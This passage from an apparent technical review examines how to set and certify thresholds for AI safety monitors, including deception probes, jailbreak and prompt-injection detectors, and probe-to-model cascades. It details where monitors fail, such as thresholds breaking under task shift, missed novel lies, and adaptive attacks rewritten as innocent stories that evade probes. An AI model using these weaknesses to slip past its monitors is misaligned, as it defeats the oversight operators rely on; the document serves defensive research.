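With 199 safe sequences and a 5% limit, the number of false alarms plus one can be at most 10, so the threshold can allow up to nine.

The extra term B / (n + 1) comes from assigning the new case the largest possible loss, B. If the operator could include the new case's actual loss when choosing the threshold, the expected loss would be at most α, because each of the 200 cases is equally likely to be the new one. Using the largest possible loss instead can only raise the threshold, which can't increase the number of false alarms.

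This reasoning fails if a higher threshold sometimes increases the loss. That can happen, for example, when the loss counts both false alarms and misses, because a higher threshold reduces false alarms but adds misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the average loss can then exceed the limit by almost any amount.

The conformal threshold is often the same as an ordinary one. An operator who tolerated false alarms on 5% of 199 sequences would also allow at most nine. In such cases, the conformal method adds a proof, with clearly stated assumptions, that the threshold keeps the false alarm rate within the target on average.

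The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a threshold with an FPR above the limit. With the 23 harmless cases in Gao's test, conformal risk control would have permitted one false alarm at a 10% limit. Gao's monitor abstained because its limit had to hold with high confidence, which requires more data.

### Monitoring a response as it unfolds

A monitor that checks a response after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts false alarms per response. Its monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a threshold, and a safe response counts as one false alarm if this happens at any step. The threshold is set with conformal risk control, or with a stricter version whose guarantee holds for most calibration sets.

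They compared these single thresholds with sequential tests called e-valuators, which estimate how scores are distributed at every step and accumulate evidence as the response grows. One task was to detect wrong solutions to maths problems. The single thresholds kept false alarms within the limit. One of the two e-valuators exceeded it when monitoring Mistral-7B at limits of 5% and 10%, although it also caught the most wrong solutions at low limits. The single thresholds raised their correct alarms after about half of the solution on average, much earlier than the e-valuators did. (The averages cover only the wrong solutions that each method caught, so a method that also catches difficult cases late will look slower.)

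For detecting harmful text, the quality of the classifier's score mattered more than the statistical method. The monitors caught nearly all harmful responses in one dataset using a classifier trained for the task, but fewer than 80% in another using a general-purpose safety classifier. An e-valuator did best on the second dataset.

Most of these scores came from separate models that read the text, and none came from activation probes. Schirmer and colleagues also tried the probabilities that the monitored model gave to its own tokens, which take almost no extra compute to obtain. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, these probabilities caught around half of the wrong solutions, while the separate model caught more than 90%.

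### Conformal thresholds on activation probes

*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a conformal threshold on a linear probe that detects requests outside a service's scope, such as a medical question to a shopping assistant. On new inputs like those in the calibration set, the probe's false rejection rate stayed close to the target. Detection was less reliable. In one test with an unfamiliar kind of out-of-scope text, the probe had an AUROC of 0.75 and caught 40% of the text. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC, 0.84, but caught none of it. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover the true positive rate, so it was equally valid for both detectors.

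Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, use probes that abstain. Their linear probes read the last token of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B and predict what the model is about to do. If the probe isn't confident enough, it defers and the model simply carries on. They aimed for at least 90% of the probe's predictions to be right:

| What the probe predicts | Answer rate | Correct when it answers |
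|---|---|---|
| Refusal of malicious requests | Over 83% | Over 90% |
| Refusal of unanswerable questions, two datasets | Over 15% and over 44% | Over 90% |
| Failure to follow a JSON format, three datasets | Over 8% on two, 0% on the third | As low as 84% |

The JSON result missed the target. The conformal guarantee doesn't rule that out, because Ashok and May tuned the confidence threshold without the correction for a new case. They chose the lowest threshold at which 90% of the probe's answers on a validation set were right. A probe that is right 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine of ten validation answers right, and trying many thresholds raises the chance that one reaches 90% by luck. Conformal risk control wouldn't apply directly to accuracy among answered cases either, because that accuracy can go up or down as the threshold rises.

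### Phishing and jailbreaks

Two detectors from late 2026 use conformal limits for opposite purposes. Both classify text and neither reads activations.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, limit false alarms in an email filter. They compared thresholds tuned on a validation set with conformal thresholds from 2,000 legitimate emails, both aiming for an FPR of 1%:

| Classifier | Distinct scores | FPR, tuned | FPR, conformal | TPR, tuned | TPR, conformal |
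|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The prompted models gave so few distinct scores that thousands of emails were tied. GPT-4o had no threshold with an FPR between 0.1% and 1.5%, so meeting the 1% limit meant missing almost half of the phishing and spam. Averaging three randomised runs gave finer scores and a TPR of 73.2%. Activation probes produce nearly continuous scores, so BERT is the closer comparison. The conformal method changed very little for BERT.

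The p-values can also determine graded responses. The filter clears an email if p is above 0.10, blocks it if p is 0.005 or less, and sends it to an analyst or a specialist if p is in between. Under exchangeability, at most 10% of legitimate emails are reviewed or blocked, and at most 0.5% are blocked. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, the FPR was 2.1%, about twice the limit for that test.

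Zhang and colleagues limit misses instead. They calibrate on conversations in which an attacker gradually talks a model into a harmful answer, and choose a threshold that stops a given share of them in time. The guarantee held in all 78 combinations of dataset, setting and classifier in their main tests, but meeting it meant stopping some harmless conversations too. When the monitor was allowed to stop 5% of harmless conversations, its best versions let 3% to 13% of computer-generated attacks succeed, but 20% and 47% on two datasets of attacks written by people. Stopping 95% of the human-written attacks would therefore have meant stopping many more harmless conversations.

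### Averages can hide a bad group

A monitor with an overall FPR of 5% can still have a very high FPR for some users. Suppose 90% of honest responses are ordinary and 10% are role-play. If the monitor flags 1% of the ordinary responses and 41% of the role-play responses, its overall FPR is 5% and the guarantee holds.

An operator who knows the groups can calibrate each one separately, but needs enough cases from each. The operator can't extend the guarantee for each group to every possible input. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, when predicting a number, any method with a guarantee at every input must give intervals of infinite expected length.

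Errors can also come in clusters. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with warning systems for cars. The guarantee holds even if new cases are correlated with each other, as long as each one is exchangeable with the calibration set. This is enough for a driver who will face at most one collision, but less reassuring for the owner of a large fleet, since many warnings could fail together. The operator of a language model is in the fleet owner's position, because if one copy of the model lies in a way that the monitor misses, other copies may do the same.

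### Adjusting the calibration data

The guarantee can fail when inputs in deployment differ from the calibration inputs, even if the probe hasn't changed. Tibshirani and colleagues showed this with noise measurements on aircraft wings. After they changed the mix of test conditions, prediction intervals designed to contain the true value 90% of the time contained it only 82.2% of the time.

Their remedy gives each calibration case a weight w, equal to how much more common such inputs are in use than in calibration. In the formula for p, each case then counts by its weight:

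p = (weight of the new case + weights of calibration cases scoring at or above it) / (all weights, including the new case's).

Suppose role-play makes up 10% of honest responses in calibration and 50% in use. Each role-play response gets a weight of 5 (50% / 10%) and each ordinary one gets 5/9 (50% / 90%). With 90 ordinary and 9 role-play calibration cases and a new role-play response, the weights add up to 50 + 45 + 5 = 100. If the two calibration cases that score at or above the new response are both role-play, p rises from 0.03 to 15/100 = 0.15, and the monitor no longer raises an alarm. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, from 99 to about 36 by the rule of thumb that Tibshirani and colleagues use.

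The weights were easy to calculate here because only the share of role-play had changed. If the operator doesn't know what changed, they have to calculate the weights by comparing the old and new densities of whole activations, which have thousands of dimensions. Tibshirani and colleagues successfully estimated weights for five-dimensional wing data by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, but they expect this to be difficult in high dimensions. The method fails when the classifier can separate old from new perfectly. Afrin and Shihab had this problem with the answers that their LLM judges assessed.

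*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the method also requires the relation between inputs and labels to stay the same. For a deception monitor, this means a given activation must be equally likely to come from a lie before and after the shift. Training the monitored model further could easily change that probability.

### Learning from errors as they happen

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid weights altogether. Their method changes the error level after every case:

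new level = old level + γ × (target − error),

where the error is 1 if the prediction set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step such as 0.005. With a target of 5%, an error lowers the level by 0.00475, which makes the next prediction sets larger. A correct prediction raises it by 0.00025, so 19 correct predictions cancel one error. Over a long enough run, the error rate approaches 5% no matter how the data change. In a test on share prices, intervals without this adjustment failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones stayed close to their target.

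The guarantee covers only the average error rate over the whole stream, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee. A 5% error rate over 20 equally busy weeks could mean that every prediction in one week was wrong. The average can also take a long time to approach the target. With the settings above, the bound that Gibbs and Candès prove guarantees an average within one percentage point of the target only after about 19,000 cases.

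A bigger problem for deception monitors is that the update needs the true label after every prediction. When forecasting share prices, the operator gets that label the next day. But if a monitor passes a lie and nobody finds out, the operator records a correct prediction. The method then raises the error level, which makes the monitor more likely to miss the next lie. Limiting false alarms this way is more feasible, because reviewers see every false alarm and, if deception is rare, nearly all the cases that pass are honest.

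An operator can at least test whether the alarm rate has risen. Li and colleagues keep a running product that starts at 1. For an expected alarm rate of 5% and a suspected rate of 20%, each alarm multiplies the product by 4 (0.20 / 0.05) and each pass multiplies it by 0.84 (0.80 / 0.95). If the alarm rate really is at most 5%, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the operator can check it after every response. If the rate is 20%, the product typically reaches 20 after roughly two dozen responses. The test can't distinguish between honest responses scoring higher and lies becoming more common.

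### A limit on misses covers only familiar lies

An operator can use the same rank argument to limit missed lies as to limit false alarms, and it requires few examples. With 19 known lies, the operator can set the threshold at the lowest of their scores. A new lie is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so it falls below the threshold and is missed at most 5% of the time. Luo and colleagues tune warning systems for drivers and robots this way, using about 1/ε dangerous examples for a miss rate of ε.

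However, the new lie has to be exchangeable with the 19, and researchers get nearly all their examples by instructing or training models to lie. Cooney and colleagues' median AUROCs for an Apollo-style probe, 0.91 on prompted lies and 0.75 on trained ones, give a rough idea of how much the miss rate could rise when the new lies are of a different kind. Assume again that all scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that honest responses score the same in both settings. A threshold that misses 5% of the prompted lies would then miss 24% of the trained ones and flag 40% of honest responses.

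Zhang and colleagues tested for this kind of failure by calibrating their jailbreak monitor on some attack strategies and testing it on others. The limit on misses held in most cases, but not all. They could check this because they had examples of the unfamiliar attacks. An operator has no examples of lies that no model has yet told under observation, and so can't calculate the miss rate for them or check whether the limit holds.

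## How much data does a false-alarm limit need?

An operator usually has one calibration set and must use the threshold it gives. Average-case conformal control keeps the false positive rate (FPR) within the limit on average over many calibration sets, so the FPR at any one threshold can exceed it. An operator who wants 95% confidence that their threshold meets a 5% limit needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, and a 0.1% limit requires about 3,000. Gao tested four activation monitors against this stricter standard in October 2026, and none met all of the audit's requirements for a working alarm.

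### A threshold that holds with 95% confidence

Gao's rule sorts the scores of m harmless calibration cases from highest to lowest, uses one of them as the threshold, and raises an alarm for any new score strictly above it. The highest score is the safest choice. If s is the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed, any threshold at or above s has an FPR of at most 5%. The highest calibration score can break that limit only if all m calibration cases score s or lower. Each does so with probability 0.95, so the chance that all of them do is 0.95^m.

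For a limit α and an accepted risk δ of breaking it, the operator therefore needs (1 − α)^m ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

With α and δ both at 0.05, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the minimum is 59.

| Limit on the FPR | Harmless cases for 95% confidence | Harmless cases for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

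At 95% confidence, certifying a false-alarm limit of α takes a minimum of roughly 3/α honest cases, so a limit ten times as strict needs ten times as many. If one response in 10,000 is a lie, even an FPR of 0.1% produces about ten false alarms for every lie, and certifying 0.01% would take about 30,000 independent honest cases. The same formula applies to missed lies. An operator needs 59 known lies to be 95% confident of missing at most 5% of them, whereas 19 are enough if the limit only has to hold on average.

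The formula is older than language-model monitors. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) give it for any classifier that outputs a score, in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. Two of their examples are swapped. A 10% limit at 95% confidence actually needs 29 cases, and a 5% limit at 90% confidence needs 45. They also tested the obvious alternative of picking the lowest threshold that no more than 5% of the harmless calibration cases exceed. In 1,000 simulated datasets with about 500 harmless cases each, the true FPR was above 5% about half the time, and cross-validation didn't help.

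Conformal risk control is a little more cautious than this but has the same weakness. Given 19 harmless scores and a 5% limit, it sets the threshold at the highest score. The FPR averages 5% across such thresholds, but it exceeds the limit for 38% of them (0.95^19).

With more data, the operator can choose a lower threshold and catch more bad cases. At a 5% limit, the threshold can be the second-highest score with 93 harmless cases and the third-highest with 124. If the threshold is the r-th highest of m scores, its true FPR follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution. Gao's rule picks the largest r for which the 95th percentile of this distribution is within the limit. Tied scores only make the rule stricter. In one of Gao's tests, 372 cases allowed r = 12, so 11 calibration cases, or 3%, scored above the threshold. In another, 69 cases allowed only the highest score, whose FPR averages about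 1.4%. A set that is barely large enough therefore gives a valid threshold that is much stricter than the operator asked for.

With less data than the minimum, the rule returns no threshold and the monitor abstains on every case. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) gives an example from factory inspection. With 150 normal items, an inspector can certify a limit of 2% but not 1%, because even setting the threshold at the highest score gives only 78% confidence in the 1% limit.

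### What counts as one case?

The m in the formula counts independent cases, and the steps of one task are rarely independent. The operator also pays for false alarms by the task, since one of them can interrupt the whole thing. If each of n steps has an FPR of p and the steps are independent, the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 5%, Gao gives these values:

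| Steps in the task | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

Unless false alarms are independent across steps, the share of ten-step tasks with at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. It is 5% if the false alarms hit the same tasks at every step, and 50% if no task has more than one. Measuring the per-step rate on more steps doesn't narrow this range, because the rate doesn't show how the alarms are distributed across tasks.

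The remedy is to set the threshold using the highest score from each task. This takes about as much data as lowering the per-step limit. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over ten independent steps, the per-step limit would have to be 0.51%, and certifying that limit takes 585 independent steps. Using the highest scores takes 59 tasks of ten steps each, or 590 steps, and the resulting threshold is valid however the steps within a task depend on each other.

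Alfano and colleagues set the threshold of their cyber-misuse probe in a similar way, using 3,846 harmless records of agents at work. A record counted as one false alarm if any part of it crossed the threshold.

### Four monitors under fixed limits

None of the four probes in Gao's audit detects deception. One detects high-stakes inputs, using data from McKenzie and colleagues. Another predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, using the model's activations before it generates a response.

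The other two involve monitoring agents. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the output of a tool that the agent uses. The probe reads the agent's activations just after it receives that output and predicts whether the agent will carry out the attacker's goal. In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent works in customer-management software, and before each browser action the probe predicts whether the task will fail.

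Gao set thresholds for FPR limits of 5% and 10%, both with 95% confidence, and then measured the FPR and the true positive rate (TPR) on separate test cases. These are the results for the probes that use activations alone:

| What the probe predicts | Negative cases for calibration | AUROC | 5% limit: FPR, TPR | 10% limit: FPR, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes input | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50.0% | 2.0%, 64.6% |
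| Refusal | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8%, 71.9% | 8.7%, 77.8% |
| Agent follows injected instructions | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5.3% | 18.7%, 52.6% |
| Web task fails | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao counts all runs of one task template as a single case. The web monitor's test runs alone contained 2,237 browser actions, but its calibration set had only 23 negative cases, and a 10% limit needs 29. Gao therefore sets no threshold and records an abstention, rather than reporting a 0% FPR for a monitor that cannot raise alarms.

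The thresholds for high-stakes inputs and refusals kept within their limits, but neither probe reached the TPR of at least 80% that Gao required at either limit. For refusals at the 5% limit, more calibration data would not have raised the TPR to 80%, because even an uncertified threshold, placed at the nominal 5% point of the calibration scores, caught only 74.8%. Too many refusals score no higher than the top few percent of the other requests. For high-stakes inputs, the small calibration set is probably part of the problem, since the monitor's false-alarm rate was only 1% when the limit allowed 5%.

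Activations still improved detection in these two settings. At the 5% limit, a monitor that used only text features caught 37.8% of high-stakes inputs, and one that combined text and activations caught 64.2%.

Training a probe specifically for low FPRs may help, though the evidence is mixed. Gao retrained the refusal probe to rank cases well at FPRs below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. A version aimed at the 5% limit lowered the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao had already seen the test results by then and treats both experiments as exploratory.

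### When the certificate is valid but the limit fails

In the prompt-injection test, detection was poor and the threshold didn't transfer. Each case is one attack on one task, which the agent attempts up to ten times. In each case, the highest-scoring safe attempt can cause a false alarm, and the highest-scoring unsafe attempt can lead to a detection. Of the 82 test cases, 75 had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both.

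A secondary version of the probe, which averages activations over the whole request instead of reading the last token, had an AUROC of 0.92. At its 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 positive cases, and at its 10% threshold it caught four. The high AUROC contrasts with the low detection rate partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection rate counts cases. Zero out of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%, but even that would be very poor for a probe that ranks attempts this well.

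The main version had a different problem at the 10% limit. Calibration gave 95% confidence that the FPR at its threshold was at most 8.9%, but 14 of the 75 cases with safe attempts (18.7%) raised a false alarm. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.17%, so Gao concludes that the two sets differed. The user tasks in the test set did not appear in the calibration set. The text-only monitor had a slightly higher false-alarm rate, 20%, so the cause is not specific to activations.

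Some kinds of task also produced far more false alarms than others. At the 5% limit, both of the text-only monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack. Its FPR was 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall. Gao's certificate covers only the overall rate, so a monitor can satisfy it and still exceed the limit on one kind of task.

A much larger calibration set doesn't prevent such differences. Alfano and colleagues set a threshold to flag 5% of their 3,846 harmless records. It flagged 5.44% of harmless records in their own test set but only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from an outside collection. With thousands of calibration cases, chance would move the FPR by less than a percentage point, so most of that gap reflects a real difference between the two sources.

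The choice of unit affected Gao's results almost as much as the choice of data. When Gao counted a single attempt per case and recalibrated, the text-only monitor caught 36% of the bad cases at the 5% false-alarm limit, compared with 5% with ten attempts per case. More attempts give each harmless task more chances to score high, which raises the threshold. The single-attempt figure rests on only 14 positive cases, and for six of the ten possible choices of attempt, there were too few calibration cases to certify a 5% threshold. A threshold from a test with ten attempts per case is therefore a poor fit for an agent that never retries a task, and vice versa.

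Gao acknowledges that some of these results rest on little data. The injection test had 38 positive cases, but its plan required 40, so Gao labels it as having insufficient support. The web test had 28 negative cases, one short of its minimum. Both agent tests use one layer of one model with 7 billion parameters. The high-stakes and refusal analyses are retrospective, because earlier results on those datasets were already known. In the refusal data, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set, although leaving them out changed the TPR by only about one percentage point. The four tests are case studies, so they can't show how often activation monitors fail in general.

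### When a procedure declines to certify

Gao's rule sets one limit on one kind of error. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general procedure that can enforce several limits at once. It also covers error rates that conformal risk control can't handle, such as the error rate among the cases a monitor answers.

For each candidate threshold, the procedure assumes that the threshold exceeds the limit and calculates how likely the calibration set would then be to contain so few errors. If that probability is small enough, it accepts the threshold. Suppose the limit is a 5% FPR and a threshold produces no false alarms on 59 harmless cases. If its true FPR were above 5%, the chance of this would be at most 4.8%, so the threshold passes at a 5% risk. With 58 cases the figure is 5.1%, so the threshold fails.

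Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. The operator can divide the accepted risk of passing a bad threshold among the tests, or fix their order beforehand and stop at the first failure, which lets each test use the full accepted risk. If no threshold passes, the procedure returns none.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this procedure on a probe that predicts whether a robot is about to fail. The probe reads the activations of a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The researchers wanted 90% confidence that the probe would both stay within a maximum FPR and detect at least a minimum share of failures before they happened. They repeated the experiment 14 times with different divisions of the data.

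For comparison, they also set conformal thresholds that limit only the FPR. The last two columns give the share of runs in which the measured FPR was within the limit, first on familiar tasks and then on new ones:

| FPR limit | Required early detection | Runs certified | Certified runs: familiar, new | Conformal runs: familiar, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 100%, 86% | 57%, 14% |
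| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 100%, 71% | 57%, 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 100%, 75% | 57%, 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 100%, 86% | 57%, 0% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 100%, 60% | 64%, 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 100%, 40% | 71%, 0% |

The procedure thus left 4 to 7 of the 14 runs uncertified. The researchers report no certified runs at an FPR limit of 10%. They had only 66 to 90 successful episodes for calibration in each run, and they split the accepted risk among 40 starting points for the search. By the formula above, a 10% limit then requires at least 57 successful episodes with no false alarms, not counting the detection requirement.

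The number of refusals is weak evidence about robot probes in general. For each FPR limit, Podolinsky and colleagues chose the highest detection requirement that they could certify in at least half of the runs, which capped refusals at seven in any row. The comparison with conformal thresholds also needs some care, because those thresholds are designed to meet the limit on average, and on familiar tasks their average FPR was at about the limit or below. The certified thresholds were much stricter, with an average FPR of 10.4% on familiar tasks at the 20% limit, compared with 19.2% for the conformal ones.

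A refusal is useful because it comes before deployment, when the operator can still collect more cases, relax a limit or choose another monitor. If the operator asks only for a limit on false alarms, whether the method refuses depends on the number of cases, the limit and the confidence level, not on the probe. For example, one could have calculated that 23 cases were too few for Gao's web monitor before training it. If the operator also requires a minimum detection rate, a refusal can mean that the probe separates good and bad cases too poorly, in which case more calibration data may not help.

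Neither kind of request protects against a change in the tasks. At the 50% limit, six of the ten certified robot monitors exceeded their false-alarm limit on new tasks. Gao's prompt-injection monitor had a valid certificate when its false-alarm rate reached 18.7%.

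## When should a monitor abstain, and who should decide instead?

A monitor should abstain when a review is less of a burden than the mistake it is likely to prevent. Gao's web monitor abstained on every case for a different reason, which was a lack of calibration data. Even a monitor with a valid threshold has to pass some cases on, and which ones depends on how much harm its mistakes would do.

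### Three actions and three costs

Suppose that passing a bad case costs L, blocking a harmless one costs B, and reviewing any case costs R. Correct decisions cost nothing, and for now the reviewer is always right. If a case is bad with probability p, the expected costs are

pass: pL,  block: (1 − p)B,  review: R.

Review is cheaper than passing if R < pL, so p has to be above R/L. It is cheaper than blocking if R < (1 − p)B, so p has to be below 1 − R/B. The monitor should therefore escalate when

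R/L < p < 1 − R/B,

pass the case if p is lower, and block it if p is higher.

With L = 1000, B = 10 and R = 1, the limits are 0.1% and 90%. A response with a 5% probability of being deceptive has an expected loss of 50 if it passes, 9.5 if the monitor blocks it, and 1 if someone reviews it. Without a reviewer, the monitor should block whenever p is above B/(L + B), which is about 1%. At that threshold, passing and blocking both have an expected loss of 9.9, so review is never worthwhile if R is above 9.9.

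Chow derived this kind of rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the usual version for two classes, with a loss of 1 for either mistake and c for abstention. The classifier then abstains when p is between c and 1 − c. If the two mistakes have different losses, the range is no longer symmetric around 0.5. In the example, escalation starts at a probability that most people would call safe, because the loss for a missed lie is so high.

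### When the probability is wrong

The limits apply to true probabilities. Suppose an operator applies them to a probe's output probabilities, and the probe is miscalibrated in one of two ways. It may be overconfident to a degree that temperature scaling with T = 2 would correct, or it may have been trained on data that was half deceptive, although only one response in 10,000 is deceptive in use.

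| Stated probability | True probability, overconfident probe | True probability, wrong base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.00001% |
| 90% | 75% | 0.09% |

The overconfident probe passes responses with up to a 3.1% probability of deception. At that upper limit, passing has an expected loss of 31, compared with 1 for a review. The probe also starts blocking at 75%, but that error adds much less expected loss. The probe with the wrong base rate blocks responses that are almost certainly honest. When the true probability of deception is 0.09%, blocking has an expected loss of about 10, compared with 0.9 for passing.

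*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) recommends choosing thresholds from the true and false positive rates measured at each possible score. This works because the operator only needs to know which side of each threshold a case is on, not its exact probability.

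At a base rate of one in 10,000, lowering the escalation threshold is worthwhile as long as the TPR rises at least ten times as fast as the FPR, which an ordinary test set can check. But for blocking to be better than review, a score has to be about 90,000 times as common among lies as among honest responses, and a test with a few thousand honest responses can't establish that. So when deception is this rare, an operator with these costs has no good evidence for blocking any response on the probe's score alone, and should send even the highest-scoring responses to review.

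### How much does the monitor decide itself?

Two numbers describe a monitor that abstains. The answer rate is the share of cases it decides itself, and the selective risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. Suppose half of all cases are deceptive and the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.92. Widening the range of scores on which the monitor abstains has this effect:

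| Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 15.9% |
| 76% | 8.8% |
| 52% | 4.4% |
| 31% | 2.0% |
| 16% | 0.8% |

A model's accuracy on the questions it answers means little without its answer rate, and vice versa. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was surest of, so a fair comparison needs equal answer rates.

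They also found a reason to keep the decision to abstain outside the model. Models that learn to abstain in training tend to get stuck at one answer rate, but an operator with a limited number of reviewers needs to be able to adjust it. At the same answer rate, a probe with an adjustable threshold, applied to a model trained only for accuracy, had an average selective risk 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than three methods that train the model to abstain. The questions were factual and did not involve deception.

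Abstaining on low-confidence cases reduces selective risk, the error rate on the cases a probe decides, only if the probe's confident decisions are right more often than its other decisions. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy on the decided cases if and only if no confidence band is more accurate than the cases above it. Suppose a probe has high confidence in 30% of cases, mostly role-play, and gets 80% of those and 90% of the rest right. It is right 87% of the time if it decides every case, but only 80% of the time if it abstains on the low-confidence ones.

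Doku observed such reversals in film recommendations when tastes changed over time. Using the number of past ratings as a measure of confidence caused as many reversals as abstaining at random. Ensemble disagreement and information about how recent the ratings were reduced the number of reversals from three to one or two.

The quality of the confidence signal also determines how many cases people must review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that audit medical records. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had similar accuracy (72.8% and 72.5%), but qualifying at a reliability target of 76% required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Chatrath and colleagues choose the qualifying policy with the least human review on one set of cases and test it on another, so a policy that did well on the first set by chance can still fail on the second.

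When deception is rare, selective risk is misleading even if the answer rate is known. A monitor that passes a million responses, 100 of which are lies, has an answer rate of 100% and a selective risk of 0.01%, even though it misses every lie. Operators should therefore count missed lies separately from false alarms.

### Passing cases to a larger model

The reviewer can be a larger model rather than a person. In a cascade, the probe checks every case and escalates some to the larger model, which may send a few on to people. If the probe uses a thousandth as much compute per case as the larger model and escalates 5% of cases, the cascade uses 5.1% as much compute as running the larger model on everything.

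McKenzie and colleagues built a cascade for high-stakes conversations. When a conversation's probe score was among the closest to the median, they sent it to a language model and averaged the two scores. They used the median instead of 0.5 because the probe was poorly calibrated. Across a range of compute budgets, the combination had a higher average AUROC than either part alone, except when the language model was Llama-3.3-70B, which needed the most compute. The cascade matched a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama judging every case alone, while sending that Llama only the 40% of cases on which the probe was least certain. Even a small Gemma model that was worse than the probe improved the result, so the two must make different mistakes.

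Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score fell between the two classes. In traffic with 100 lies per million responses, the median score is that of a typical honest response. Sending the middle 10% of each million to the larger model would cover 100,000 ordinary responses and none of the suspicious ones.

Kramár and colleagues faced a more realistic mix when they built probes for prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. To choose the two thresholds of their cascade, they start by sending every prompt to the larger model. They then let the probe pass the lowest-scoring prompts and flag the highest-scoring ones, at each step extending the end that adds the least error per call saved. The error can fall at first, because the probe is right about some prompts that the larger model gets wrong.

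Their overall error is a weighted average, with a weight of 50 on the FPR for ordinary prompts and 5 on the share of attacks missed. Ordinary prompts are far more common than attacks, so a single missed attack can still count for more than a single false alarm. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a missed attack counts about 100 times as much as a false alarm, the same ratio as L to B above.

| Classifier | Ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Overall error |
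|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Probe using short windows | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe, mean of tokens | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |

When the window probe sent 8% of prompts to Flash, the two together had a lower error than either alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence that cascades cut costs is stronger than the evidence that they reduce error.

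The older probes were trained on short prompts and missed nearly all attacks hidden in long ones. A cascade never sends such attacks to the larger model if they score below the lower threshold. Kramár and colleagues also warn that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. When Gemini rewrote attacks as innocent-looking stories, the window probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

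### Anthropic's cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a cascade with a different routing rule. The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates every exchange that scores above a threshold. A fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 then scores the exchange too, and the final value is

z = 0.55 × (probe's z) + 0.45 × (classifier's z).

The second stage therefore can't simply override the first. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the final value is still 1.3.

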